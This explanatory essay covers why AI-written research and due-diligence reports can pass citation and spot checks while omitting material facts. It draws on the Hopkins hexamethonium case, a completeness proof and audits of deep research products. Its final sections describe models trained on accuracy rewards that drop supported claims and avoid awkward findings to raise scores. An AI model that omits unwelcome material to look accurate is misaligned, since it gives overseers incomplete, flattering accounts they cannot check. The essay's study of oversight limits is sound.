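# Checking AI-written syntheses, reviews and due-diligence reports for omissions

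## What is the difference between checking what a report says and checking what it leaves out?

An AI research assistant searches a body of documents and writes an answer or report with citations. Companies sell an extended version, called "deep research", that may open hundreds of sources before it writes anything. People use these systems to produce summaries, literature reviews (what published research has found on a question) and due-diligence reports (what a buyer or investor should know about a company before committing money). Readers usually ask for a report because they have no time to go through the sources themselves, so they rely on checking the report.

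In a claim check, a reader opens the source behind a statement and sees whether the two agree. A spot check is a set of claim checks on a sample of the statements. A reader who asks whether the report leaves out something important has no statement to start from. This difficulty is much older than AI, and one well-documented example comes from medicine.

### The hexamethonium study

In 2001, researchers at Johns Hopkins University were studying how a deep breath protects healthy lungs against asthma-like narrowing of the airways. As part of the study, healthy volunteers inhaled hexamethonium, a nerve-blocking drug that doctors had prescribed for high blood pressure in the 1950s and 1960s. Ellen Roche, a 24-year-old technician at the university's asthma and allergy centre, was the third volunteer to take it. She went into intensive care on 9 May, five days after inhaling the drug, and died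 on 2 June (Gitlin, 2002, *Knapp appoints committee to investigate research ethics*).

Alkis Togias, who led the study, had checked the drug's safety by searching PubMed, the public index of medical journals, and consulting a current textbook. The protocol he sent to the hospital's institutional review board, the committee that must approve research on people, cited four reports in which 20 people had inhaled hexamethonium without apparent harm. White (2020) points out in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* that other databases and older textbooks carried warnings. After the death, Hopkins's investigators found several reports of lung damage published between 1953 and 1962, and a review article from 1972. One of the missed papers, by Robillard, Riopelle and colleagues (1955), had a title that was enough to reveal the problem, *Pulmonary Complications During Treatment with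 Hexamethonium*.

The federal Office for Human Research Protections sent a team to Baltimore and then suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Hopkins. Its letter to the university (OHRP, 2001) said that neither the investigators nor the board had obtained the literature on lung toxicity, though it was "readily available" through routine searches of MEDLINE (the main database behind PubMed) and the internet, and in recent textbooks on lung pathology. Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death?* reproduces an article that cites the *Baltimore Sun*'s conclusion that Togias had made "a good-faith effort", and adds that PubMed then went back only to 1966. Both accounts may be right, though they seem to conflict. PubMed had no papers from the 1950s, but the 1972 review fell within the years it covered, and later publications cited the older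 work.

If a careful member of the review board had checked the protocol's four citations, the citations would very probably have passed. One was a 1978 study from the University of California, San Francisco, which Togias had reportedly cited as his principal evidence that the drug was safe to inhale in large doses. Two volunteers in that study had become ill after inhaling hexamethonium, one of them seriously, and the researchers left this out of their paper, according to California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins*. *Second US institute investigates use of drug in asthma trial* (Josefson, 2001) reported that the university went back to the data only after Roche's death. A reader who compared the protocol with the 1978 paper would have found that the two agreed, but would not have learned about the illnesses or the 1950s literature.

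### Forty true claims

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to buy a manufacturer. The seller gives it access to 5,000 documents (contracts, accounts, permits, emails), and the firm passes them to an AI research assistant. The assistant returns a report of 40 claims, all of them true and each citing a different document. Among the 4,960 documents the report doesn't cite is a two-page letter promising the manufacturer's largest customer, which provides half its revenue, that it can cancel its contract if the manufacturer is sold. Readers of the report won't learn about this letter.

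The 5,000 documents are the source collection, which is everything the report was supposed to draw on, whether or not anyone read it. A checker who follows every citation opens 40 documents, or 0.8% of the collection, and finds no errors.

Two measures from the study of search engines describe what has happened. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, use them to score AI research assistants on 900 questions, many of which ask for a full list of things that meet some condition. Write S for the set of items that the assistant submits and G for the set of correct items. Then:

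precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|

Precision and recall both start from the number of correct items that the assistant submitted. Precision divides that number by the total it submitted, and recall divides it by the total it should have submitted.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because they have different denominators. Precision divides by S, which anyone holding the report can count. Recall divides by G, and to know its size somebody must go through the collection or already have a reliable list. Gupta and colleagues had such lists because annotators wrote each question with its answer. Three reviewers then researched the question independently without seeing that answer, and the team dropped questions that turned out to be ambiguous. A firm with 5,000 unread documents has no such list, so it can measure precision with some patience but can only guess at recall.

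Recall also doesn't fully measure what matters to the buyer, because it gives every fact the same weight. Suppose the collection holds 41 relevant facts, the 40 in the report and the one in the letter. The report's precision is 100%, its recall is 40/41 (about 98%), and its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) is about 0.99, which would be an excellent result on a benchmark. A second report that includes the letter but leaves out ten facts about leases and permits has a recall of 31/41 (about 76%), but the buyer would be much better off with it. The first report has a material omission, meaning a missing item that would have changed the reader's conclusion or decision.

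### Four ways to lose a document

The letter could have dropped out at any of four points, and the finished report might read exactly the same in each case.

The assistant may never have searched the place where the letter was. Perhaps the seller kept old correspondence in a separate archive and the assistant searched only the main folders. To catch this, a checker needs a list of all the places where documents are kept and a list of those the assistant searched. The Hopkins search seems to have missed the 1950s papers in this way. If PubMed's coverage began in 1966, no search terms would have found an article from 1955.

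Another possibility is that the assistant searched the archive but did not find the letter, because it looked for "termination" and "cancellation" and the letter said the customer would be "free to source elsewhere". The checker then needs the exact queries, the search tool and its settings, and the list of results. A checker who does not already know about the letter cannot tell from these records that it is missing, and has to search the same documents using other words to see what new material comes up. Some of the hexamethonium literature, such as the 1972 review, may have been missed this way, if OHRP was right about what a routine search would have found. Confirming this would require the terms Togias typed, which OHRP's finding does not give.

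A good search returns more documents than anyone wants to read in full, so a person or a program has to screen them, often from titles and opening lines. A letter headed "December delivery schedule" goes onto the discard pile, the documents that a search or screening step set aside as irrelevant or never opened. A checker needs that pile, and preferably the reason for each rejection. The 1955 paper could easily have been discarded too if the Hopkins search had found it. It was about patients under treatment, so a hurried screener looking for healthy volunteers who had inhaled the drug could have rejected it for what seemed a good reason.

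Last, the assistant may have opened and read the letter but not reported it. It may have judged the promise unimportant, or lost it while condensing its notes. To catch this, the checker needs a record of which documents the assistant opened, and the documents themselves, to compare with the report. The Hopkins case provides a clear example, though the omission was of an observation rather than a publication. The first volunteer to inhale hexamethonium had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The investigators knew this, but OHRP found that they did not promptly report it to the board and gave the drug to further volunteers before the symptoms had cleared.

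None of these records can replace the ones before it. Even a complete discard pile holds only documents that the search returned, and a complete query log doesn't show what is in an archive that nobody queried. So it matters which records an assistant keeps, and a checker who has only the report and its citations has none of them.

There is also no clear sign that a search is complete. Gupta and colleagues consider deciding when to stop perhaps the most critical skill their questions test, because the assistant must distinguish between something it has not found yet and something that does not exist. In their tests, some systems stopped too early, while others padded their lists with doubtful answers to increase recall. Even the most advanced systems they tested, as of January 2026, had trouble combining high recall with high precision.

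The 1978 illnesses fit none of the four. They were not in the source collection, because the people who knew about them had thought them unrelated to the drug and had not published them. Togias could have searched every index, read every result and reported all of it, and his review would still have lacked the illnesses. He might have learned of them by writing to the San Francisco researchers, but that would have enlarged the collection. So anyone who calls a report complete has to say which sources they are judging it against.

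### Complete for whom?

It also has to name a purpose. A report that reduces 5,000 documents to 40 claims leaves out nearly everything, as it should, since a reader who wanted nothing left out would have to read all 5,000. Counting omissions therefore doesn't help a checker. Making the report longer doesn't reliably fix omissions either, because a document can leave out important information while including material it doesn't need. OHRP worried that the Hopkins boards were pressing investigators to keep consent forms short, and that important information was being left out as a result. In the same letter, it complained that the standard consent form was hard to understand and contained material that might be irrelevant to some projects.

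Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader will use the report for. The customer's letter is decisive for the firm that wants to buy the manufacturer, but it hardly matters to an insurer pricing fire cover on the factory. For the insurer, a missing fire inspection would be a serious gap, though the buyer might not care about it. An assistant told only to "summarize these documents" has to guess which reader it is writing for, and a checker who has not settled the report's purpose cannot judge that guess. An assistant that judges documents one at a time could also leave out thirty complaints from minor customers because no single one would change the price, even though together they might.

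For some questions, whether the answer is complete is a matter of fact. One example in Gupta and colleagues is a request for all countries with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, based on World Bank figures for 2023. Those figures determine which countries belong on the list and whether any are missing. There is no such list for "What should we know before we buy this company?", and competent people will disagree about what to include.

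Reviewers disagreed about how much the unread literature on hexamethonium mattered. OHRP considered it part of a failure to keep the risks to volunteers as low as they should have been. But neither of the two panels that reviewed the death, one internal to Hopkins and one external, thought the older reports would have stopped the trial. The internal panel still concluded that the board had lacked "an adequate evidence base" for confidence that the inhaled drug was safe, and OHRP agreed. Four studies with a total of 20 people were too little evidence, regardless of what doctors had written in the 1950s.

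The panels were asking about the board's decision, but Roche also had to decide whether to take part. Her consent form called hexamethonium a "medication" and did not mention possible lung damage. A warning that would not have changed the board's decision might well have changed hers, since she was healthy and had nothing to gain from taking part. It seems hard to deny that the omission was material for her, even if the panels were right about the board. Nobody can test whether a missing item would have changed a decision, and people usually ask after they know the outcome.

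### Why overseers lean on citations

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully evaluate unaided. A manager faces a small, everyday version of this problem when they give an AI 5,000 documents that nobody has time to read and must then decide whether to trust its report.

Citations are the obvious place to start because they come with the report, and each takes only a few minutes to check, with a fairly definite yes or no at the end. A checker can point to a wrong citation, whereas a suspicion that something is missing gives nobody anything to correct. People may also assume, without noticing, that whoever quotes sources accurately must have searched carefully too. The Hopkins board reasoned in much the same way about a person. University officials told OHRP that the board had relied on the information Togias submitted because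 its members knew him as an experienced researcher. OHRP found that the board had neither received nor requested any information on what inhaled hexamethonium does to animals.

The inference has some basis, since care in one part of a job often goes with care in another, but quoting a document correctly and finding the right document are different skills. The assistant in the invented example was flawless at the first. *Focus of findings lost in media spotlight* (2001), a trade-press article from the month after the suspension, relayed a more demanding lesson, that review boards should run their own database searches. The Hopkins board would then have had to redo part of the work it had trusted Togias to do.

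## Why does certifying completeness require repeating the search?

Review boards and buyers can usually catch wrong statements without redoing the work they delegated, because checking a statement takes far less work than producing it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, give a short proof that there is no such shortcut in general for certifying completeness, even for a reviewer who never misjudges a document.

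The paper is about language models that write standards for marking other systems' work, such as answer keys. An answer key can include a bad answer or leave out a good one. A report drawn from a collection of documents can go wrong in the same two ways, so the proof applies to reports too.

### Two collections that look the same

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents and a report cites 20 of them. The reviewer has a relevance test that always correctly determines whether a document they pick belongs in the report. Each use of the test is a query. The reviewer doesn't know how many relevant documents the collection holds and has no other information about whether the report missed any.

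Wrong inclusions are no trouble. The reviewer tests the 20 cited documents, and after 20 queries has found every one that doesn't belong.

To learn whether anything is missing, the reviewer has to read the other 980 documents. Suppose they have time for only 979, all of them irrelevant, and number 617 remains unopened. It could be a routine invoice, in which case the report is complete, or a letter that belongs in the report. The reviewer has seen the same things in both cases, so they must reach the same conclusion in both. Declaring the report complete would be wrong if number 617 is the letter, and declining to do so would leave a complete report uncertified if it is the invoice.

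A cleverer order of queries doesn't help. The reviewer may choose each document based on earlier answers, but those answers are the same in both collections, so the choices are too. The argument applies to any document the reviewer leaves unopened, not just number 617, since any such document could be the letter.

Chen and colleagues call this Observation 2. If V is the whole collection and S is the set of documents in the report, the argument works whenever the reviewer can make fewer than |V \ S| queries. |V \ S| is the number of documents outside the report, here 1,000 − 20 = 980.

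The result applies only to certainty. Someone who has opened 979 irrelevant documents has good reason to bet that the last is irrelevant too, and a random sample can support an estimate of how much is missing. The proof also assumes that the reviewer can judge each document correctly on its own. Real reviewers make mistakes, and even a perfect test that takes documents one at a time would miss the thirty minor complaints that matter only together.

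Repeated review can therefore improve a report without making it more complete. Suppose a report cites 20 documents, 4 of which don't belong, and the collection holds 32 that do. Precision is 16/20, or 80%, and recall is 16/32, or 50%. A reviewer who strikes out the 4 bad citations raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 50%. Further rounds of the same kind of review change neither figure, because no bad citations remain.

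### Noticing a gap and ruling one out

Chen and colleagues claim to have proved only that a reviewer cannot certify that no omission exists. A reviewer may still notice one. Somebody who has bought manufacturers before might ask for the correspondence with the largest customer and find the cancellation letter in ten minutes. In the team's experiments, AI reviewers restored some of the entries that the researchers had deleted from answer keys, though most of these reviewers were much better at catching wrong additions. But a reviewer who finds no omissions cannot conclude that there are none without searching everything or knowing something about the collection as a whole.

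A critic can prove that something important is missing by pointing to one document, which anyone who doubts the critic can read. Proving that nothing important is missing generally requires a separate verdict on each of the 980 uncited documents, because any of them could be important.

Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between NP and co-NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a witness, which is evidence that can be verified quickly. (*About NP*, a set of lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, gives "certificate" as another word for it.) Suppose the problem is whether any selection of the numbers 3, 9, 14, 27 and 32 adds up to 50. The selection 9, 14 and 27 does, and checking this takes a few seconds. No selection adds up to 51, but no single selection can show that, and the obvious way to be sure is to try all 32 possible selections.

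For a problem in NP, every "yes" answer has a witness, meaning evidence that can be checked quickly, but "no" answers don't need one, as the newsletter Computer Things explains. For a problem in co-NP, every "no" answer has a witness. "Is something important missing?" is therefore like a problem in NP, and "Is the report complete?" is like one in co-NP, since a single important document that the report missed proves it incomplete.

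The analogy with NP and co-NP is only partial. Those classes concern how computing time grows as problems get larger, and by that standard going through 980 documents is easy, because doubling the collection only doubles the work. The reviewer doesn't have time to do even that. Most computer scientists also expect that NP and co-NP are different, but nobody has proved it, and the argument about document 617 doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

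Some "no" answers do have short proofs. If the five numbers had been 4, 10, 16, 28 and 32, no selection could add up to 51, because they are all even. Knowing one fact about the whole set saves trying the combinations, and people who check reports sometimes have a fact like that.

### Coverage certificates

A coverage certificate is outside information that shows whether a list is complete. Observation 2 applies only to reviewers who don't have one.

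The simplest kind is a known count. If the manufacturer's insurance policy covers seven leased sites and the report describes six leases, one is missing, but the count doesn't show which. Chen and colleagues stress that detecting a gap is different from repairing it, and somebody still has to find the lease. If the report describes seven leases, and the checker confirms that they are genuine and all different, the list is complete and nobody needs to open another document.

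Other certificates concern whole categories of papers, and the Hopkins review board could have used one. If PubMed's coverage began in 1966, that was enough to show that a search there had not covered all the years when hexamethonium was in ordinary use. The board could have known this without naming a single missing paper, but it would still have had to search older indexes to find the 1955 report on lung complications.

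With a full index, the checker can read one line per document, which may make it practical to go through all 5,000. The checker would spot the customer's letter at once if the index recorded whether each letter changed the terms of a contract, but would skip it if the index gave only its heading, "December delivery schedule".

A closed list contains every item that could belong in the answer. The World Bank's figures are such a list for the question about countries' life expectancy and immunization rates. Anyone can check each row against the question's conditions.

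The usefulness of an index or count depends on its source. The seller's index won't help a buyer find what the seller left out of it, and a count that an AI research assistant took from its own search can't show what that search missed. Chen and colleagues say that certificates are unavailable precisely when the complete set is what someone is trying to produce. That seems too strong for due diligence, where insurance schedules, payrolls and public registers often supply independent counts of sites, employees or patents. But it is right about the broader question of what a buyer should know, because nobody has a count of that.

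### Rules that a program can run

A precise rule can do the same job if a program can apply it to every item. Chen and colleagues measured how much difference this makes to language models. They wrote 240 problems, each with 15 English words and a rule such as "contains a double letter" or "has eight or more letters". The models had to list all the words that fit, and also to judge each word separately. In another version, the models wrote a short Python function expressing the rule, and the researchers ran it on all 15 words. The table gives F1 scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's openly available language model.

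| Model size (parameters) | Listing the words | Judging each word | Writing a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.999 |
| 7 billion | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.978 |
| 14 billion | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.999 |

Every function ran. So a model that produced a very poor list could still write a nearly perfect recipe for one.

A model could judge single items well and still produce a bad list. In a similar test with whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3", the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.000 when it judged numbers one at a time and 0.699 when it listed them. It had every candidate in front of it and something close to the perfect relevance test of Observation 2, but it still could not write out the set reliably in one go. Making models label each candidate helped. When a 72-billion-parameter version marked every word yes or no in a single response, its F1 rose from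 0.483 to 0.714, about the same as when it judged the words separately (0.718). The smaller models gained less.

These models answered at once, but many newer ones can first work through a problem in writing, which researchers call test-time reasoning. With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 on the word lists and 0.932 on single words. With it on, the scores were 0.976 and 0.984, a difference small enough to be chance. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning shrank the gap from 0.080 to 0.035. Chen and colleagues think that reasoning lets a model apply the rule to one candidate after another. If so, it narrows the gap by having the model do the search it had skipped. A program also goes through every item, but faster and more reliably. In both cases the search still takes place, and the rule reduces the work it takes.

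Unlike most checkers, the models had the rule in their instructions and only had to restate it. Writing software tests is harder. The model must work from a prose description and write tests that accept every correct program and reject the faulty ones, so a correct program that fails the tests is in effect an omission. One Qwen model's tests for a function that separates groups of brackets required an error on badly formed input. That requirement was not in the description, and the tests rejected the official solution because of it. Reasoning was less dependable here. It raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8's tests from 0.650 to 0.864, still below the 0.960 the model scored when judging programs, and did not improve GPT-5.1's tests at all.

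Most questions in due diligence are more like the software tests than the double letters. No program can search 5,000 documents for whatever is important to this buyer. It can search for documents that name the largest customer, and it would find the cancellation letter if the letter used a form of the name that the program recognised. The buyer could then be sure of having every document that names the customer in that form, but wouldn't know whether any other documents affect the customer without naming it.

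### What the checker has to repeat

Chen and colleagues write that discovering a missing member is "the authoring problem itself". This is accurate in their sense of authoring, which is producing the set of acceptable items. It would be misleading about a report, because writing one takes more than finding the relevant documents.

Without a coverage certificate, a checker who wants to certify that the report on the manufacturer is complete has to repeat the search and the screening. They have to look everywhere the seller keeps documents and decide whether each one could matter. They do not have to work out how the customer's right to cancel affects the price, reconcile two versions of a permit, or turn forty findings into readable pages. They also do not have to study every document closely, since some, such as a canteen menu, can be dismissed in a second.

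A checker can stop at the first material omission, because one is enough to show that the report is incomplete. The checker has to finish the search only if the report has no material omissions, so complete reports take the most work to check.

The effort needed to check for omissions depends on how much of the original work was search. If most of the work is analysis, as in valuing a company from a short set of accounts, the check may take little effort. But if 40 documents out of 5,000 matter, search and screening are probably most of the work, and a full check could take nearly as much effort as the report did.

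### Is checking easier than doing?

Many proposals for overseeing AI assume that checking work is easier than doing it. This assumption has formal support in some areas. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato argue that finding true statements about a computer program is harder than checking statements that somebody supplies. Checking a claim in a report has the same advantage, because the report supplies the claim.

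John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who research AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), have argued over how often work is easier to check than to produce. If alignment research is much easier to check than to produce, people can hand much of it to AI systems.

Wentworth has offered a counterexample about programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no general method can decide whether any given program halts. Christiano answered that a customer doesn't have to accept every program. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one he can't follow, he can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. The programmer can also supply a witness by stating that the program halts within a certain number of steps. As Computer Things points out, the checker can then run it for that many steps and see. No such witness exists for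 a program that runs forever, because a program that has run for a million steps might still stop on the next one. The checker is in the same position as the reviewer with one unopened document, except that a collection of documents is finite.

Sending work back is a good policy when the defect is visible. A buyer can return a report whose reasoning they can't follow, but a report that omits the letter reads just as well as one that includes it. The closest equivalent to requiring a program that obviously halts would be to refuse any report without a coverage certificate or a record of its search.

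Christiano also argued from everyday experience that reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth replied that this is true only because nobody expects them to catch everything. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing a problem carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write one on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. For omissions, whether such a chance is enough depends on how much harm a missed item could do. A fund that buys ten small companies a year can survive overlooking a letter, but an omission could be much more serious for a volunteer about to inhale a drug.

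Christiano also pointed out that it is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of software has a security hole, but in practice quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. Likewise, an omission is easy to confirm when a critic names the missing letter, though whether critics can be relied on to do so is a separate question. Confirming and repairing many holes still doesn't show that none remain.

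Christiano and Wentworth had discussed some of this before, in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal to build AI systems just capable enough to help with alignment research. Christiano said there that "recognition is not trivial" is a different claim from "recognition is as hard as generation", and that in mathematics and physics recognising good work is far easier than producing it. Wentworth answered that those are the fields where people have already found precise formulations of what they are looking for. His point fits what Chen and colleagues found when they gave models an exact rule.

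Christiano thought that good ciphers, too, are easier to recognise than to design. Another participant in the discussion guessed that designing AES, a standard encryption method, had taken perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning which attacks a cipher must withstand. There is still no proof that AES is secure, because nobody knows all the possible attacks. Christiano seems right that recognition is usually easier. But "secure" means that no practical attack exists, and "nothing is missing" likewise means that no omission exists. For claims of this kind, recognition may not be easier.

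Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, makes a different argument, using household goods as an example. He thinks that if he picked a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws he had not noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. He did not know what to pay attention to when he bought it. In a comment under the post, he adds that he could not check even a purported mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was the best one for him, because he does not understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions are correct.

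Several commenters objected that the post misdescribed Christiano, who did not reply there. One pointed out that verification can be easier than generation without being easy, so a hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against that belief only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaw. Another said that choosing a refrigerator isn't a formal problem, so NP has no bearing on it. Both objections seem sound. Wentworth's claim about most household goods also rests on his own impression, and he agrees that testing it would be possible but very costly.

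The refrigerator example still shows that Observation 2 assumes the reviewer can always recognise a relevant document once they open it. A first-time buyer may not know that a customer's right to cancel can ruin a purchase. They could open all 5,000 documents, read the letter containing that right, and put it back without realising that it matters. A perfect index would help them find the letter sooner, but it wouldn't help them recognise its importance.

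## What do spot checks and citation checks tell an overseer, and what do they reward?

Few buyers will repeat the search, so most will check the report's claims instead. Researchers have automated these checks, and developers now use them to compare, and sometimes train, AI research assistants.

### How a citation check works

An automated citation check splits the report into claims and then runs a claim check on each one.

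Each step of a citation check takes some judgement. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, for all of them. The model first decides whether a sentence needs a citation. A sentence like "This section covers the leases" does not. It then works out which citations belong to the sentence, because deep research systems don't attach one to every sentence. Last, it compares the sentence with the text of those sources. That text comes from the research system's log of the pages it retrieved, so a citation to an invented web address can't pass.

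*DeepTRACE*, an audit of public AI search and deep research products by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, checks each statement in an answer against all the listed sources, not only the ones it cites. For each answer, the team draws up one grid of which sources each statement cites and another of which sources support it. Comparing the grids shows where a statement cites the wrong source even though another in the list supports it. An AI model fills in the second grid, and it can make mistakes. When people made 100 of these support judgements by hand, the correlation with the model's judgements was 0.62, which the team calls moderate agreement.

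A citation can pass this kind of check even if the claim is false. In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, Tay gives the example of a report that states that the Earth is flat and faithfully cites a document that states the same thing.

The names of the measures can also mislead. Hirsch and colleagues define "citation recall" as the fraction of claims that their cited sources support. This is the usual term in research on citations, but it doesn't measure the share of relevant documents that a search found. The report on the manufacturer has a citation recall of 100%, and it would still be 100% if the assistant had left out 39 of the 40 claims.

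| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall (Hirsch and colleagues) | Claims that their cited sources support | Claims in the report that need a citation |
| Citation accuracy (Narayanan Venkit and colleagues) | Citations to a source that supports the statement | Citations in the report |
| Citation thoroughness (Narayanan Venkit and colleagues) | Citations to a source that supports the statement | All pairings of a statement with a listed source that supports it |
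| Recall, as in the study of search engines | Relevant items that the report includes | Relevant items in the source collection |

Only search recall has a denominator from outside the report. "Thoroughness" compares the report's statements with the report's own list of sources, so despite its name it doesn't measure completeness.

### Ten checks out of forty

Suppose now that two of the 40 claims are false and the buyer checks ten at random. The buyer finds nothing wrong only if both false claims are among the 30 unchecked ones, and the probability of that is

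(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56

So the chance of catching at least one is 44%. With 20 checks it rises to 76%, and a buyer who wants a 95% chance needs 31 checks. Checking all 40 catches both if the buyer judges each one correctly.

A clean result from ten checks is fairly weak evidence. If ten of the 40 claims were false, ten claims chosen at random would still all pass about 3.5% of the time. The buyer can be reasonably confident that fewer than a quarter of the claims are false, but not that all of them are true.

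The chance of finding the customer's letter this way is zero, whether after ten checks or 40, because the report doesn't cite it.

The one exception is when a cited document happens to mention the missing one. For example, the report might cite board minutes for the price of a new machine, and the same minutes might mention the promise to the customer two pages later. Ten random checks would include those minutes with a probability of 0.25, but the buyer would also have to read past the passage about the machine. It therefore makes sense to read around a cited passage.

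### What audits of deep research systems find

Hirsch and colleagues checked reports from the three open-source systems that led a public leaderboard in May 2026. On 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. A claim can fail the citation check and still be true. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations, meaning statements that went beyond the material available to the model. The rest were citation errors, such as leaving out the source of a sound statement.

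Each of these systems consists of several AI agents that pass work along. Searchers extract text from web pages, researchers turn it into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The team traced faulty sentences back to the agent where each fault began. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. But when the team judged each agent against its own inputs, the orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher.

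Citations often go missing at the last step, when the system condenses its notes. The system can also lose a whole document at that step, but tracing backwards from sentences in the finished report would not show this, because the lost document has no sentence there to start from.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a simple test for omissions. They took 168 questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. The wording often leaned one way, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. The results date from August 2025, and the products have changed since.

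| Deep research product | One-sided answers to debate questions | Statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% |
| YouChat ARI | 0.0% | 62.9% |

GPT-5's statements were by far the best supported, but more than half of its answers to debate questions gave only one side. ARI gave both sides every time, but most of its statements had no support. A buyer who spot-checked the two would reasonably have preferred GPT-5, but would not have learned which one left out the opposing case.

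These figures need some caution. The reported shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100% for GPT-5, ARI and one other system. Nothing in the definitions explains this, so the support figures may contain a mistake. Someone who asks why a thing can't work has also arguably asked for a one-sided answer. But the test for one-sidedness is lenient, because a single opposing sentence is enough to pass, however weak its point.

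### Why leaving something out can raise the score

Suppose a developer scores reports by the average support for their claims. A report has n claims with an average score of s, and the assistant is deciding whether to add another claim with an expected score of p. The change in the expected average is

(ns + p)/(n + 1) − s = (p − s)/(n + 1)

Adding the claim raises the score only if p is greater than s. An assistant whose claims average 0.95 therefore lowers its score by including any claim expected to score below 0.95, however important.

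The customer's letter is that sort of claim. A judge might not accept "free to source elsewhere" as a right to cancel. If the chance of passing is 70%, adding the letter to 40 perfect claims lowers the expected score from 1 to about 0.993. The loss is tiny, but the score includes no reward for telling the buyer about the letter. Disputed findings have the same problem, because "the evidence is mixed" may fairly summarize five studies even if no single passage in any of them supports it.

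Developers do use rewards of this kind. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a deep research agent trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For each claim, a judge rates the cited text as full, partial or no support, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. A claim without a citation scores 0 on this rating if the judge thinks it needs one. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts the method and averages over all the claims in the report, so a claim that the agent left out doesn't enter the average. The citation reward is one of several influences on training in both projects. Both also use rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain and can reward coverage.

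The same incentive can arise without training. A firm that chooses its supplier by the share of citations that pass, or pays only for reports with no failed claims, favours assistants that avoid awkward material. The arithmetic can't show whether real systems respond this way.

### What happens after training for accuracy

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used an especially strict reward, giving an answer 1 if every claim in it had support and 0 otherwise. This favours answers with fewer claims. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, an answer with 14 claims gets the reward 49% of the time and one with six gets it 74% of the time. The team foresaw this and penalised thin answers, but by at most 0.2, while one unsupported claim reduced the reward from 1 to 0.

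Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that requires answers to stick to a supplied document. The share of supported claims from MiMo-7B, a small model made by Xiaomi, rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Multiplying these figures gives about 12.1 supported claims per answer before training and 5.9 after, so the model dropped roughly half of its supported claims along with most of the unsupported ones. A second model, Qwen3-4B, changed in the same direction. They also counted a refusal to answer as fully accurate, since it contains no false claims.

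In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) had a model write ten answers to each question, then trained it on the one with the highest share of supported claims. This is much like a buyer choosing the report with the fewest errors. After training, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

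They then used reinforcement learning with accuracy as the only reward. Accuracy reached 69.7%, and the number of supported claims rose to 30.0, contrary to the simple account of the incentive. One reason may be that the team calculated accuracy by dividing the supported claims by the total plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with a single true claim therefore scored only 0.5, while an answer with ten scored 0.91.

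An AI judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for detail raised the number of supported claims to 38.3 per answer but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession, said that details of his work were "not readily available", and continued with many correct facts about immigration law. That answer would score well on a count of true claims, although it leaves out nearly everything the user wanted to know. Rewarding relevance as well as accuracy raised the preference rate to 54.4%, with 29.0 supported claims per answer.

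Greater accuracy doesn't always mean less coverage. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which weights missing facts by importance, found a visible trade-off only in the overlong answers of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation, an instruction it could have followed by leaving things out. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 questions, and an overall quality score stayed at 52.6. This is mildly reassuring, but the standard errors on citation recall were between three and four points, so part of the gain may be chance, and the quality score doesn't count omissions.

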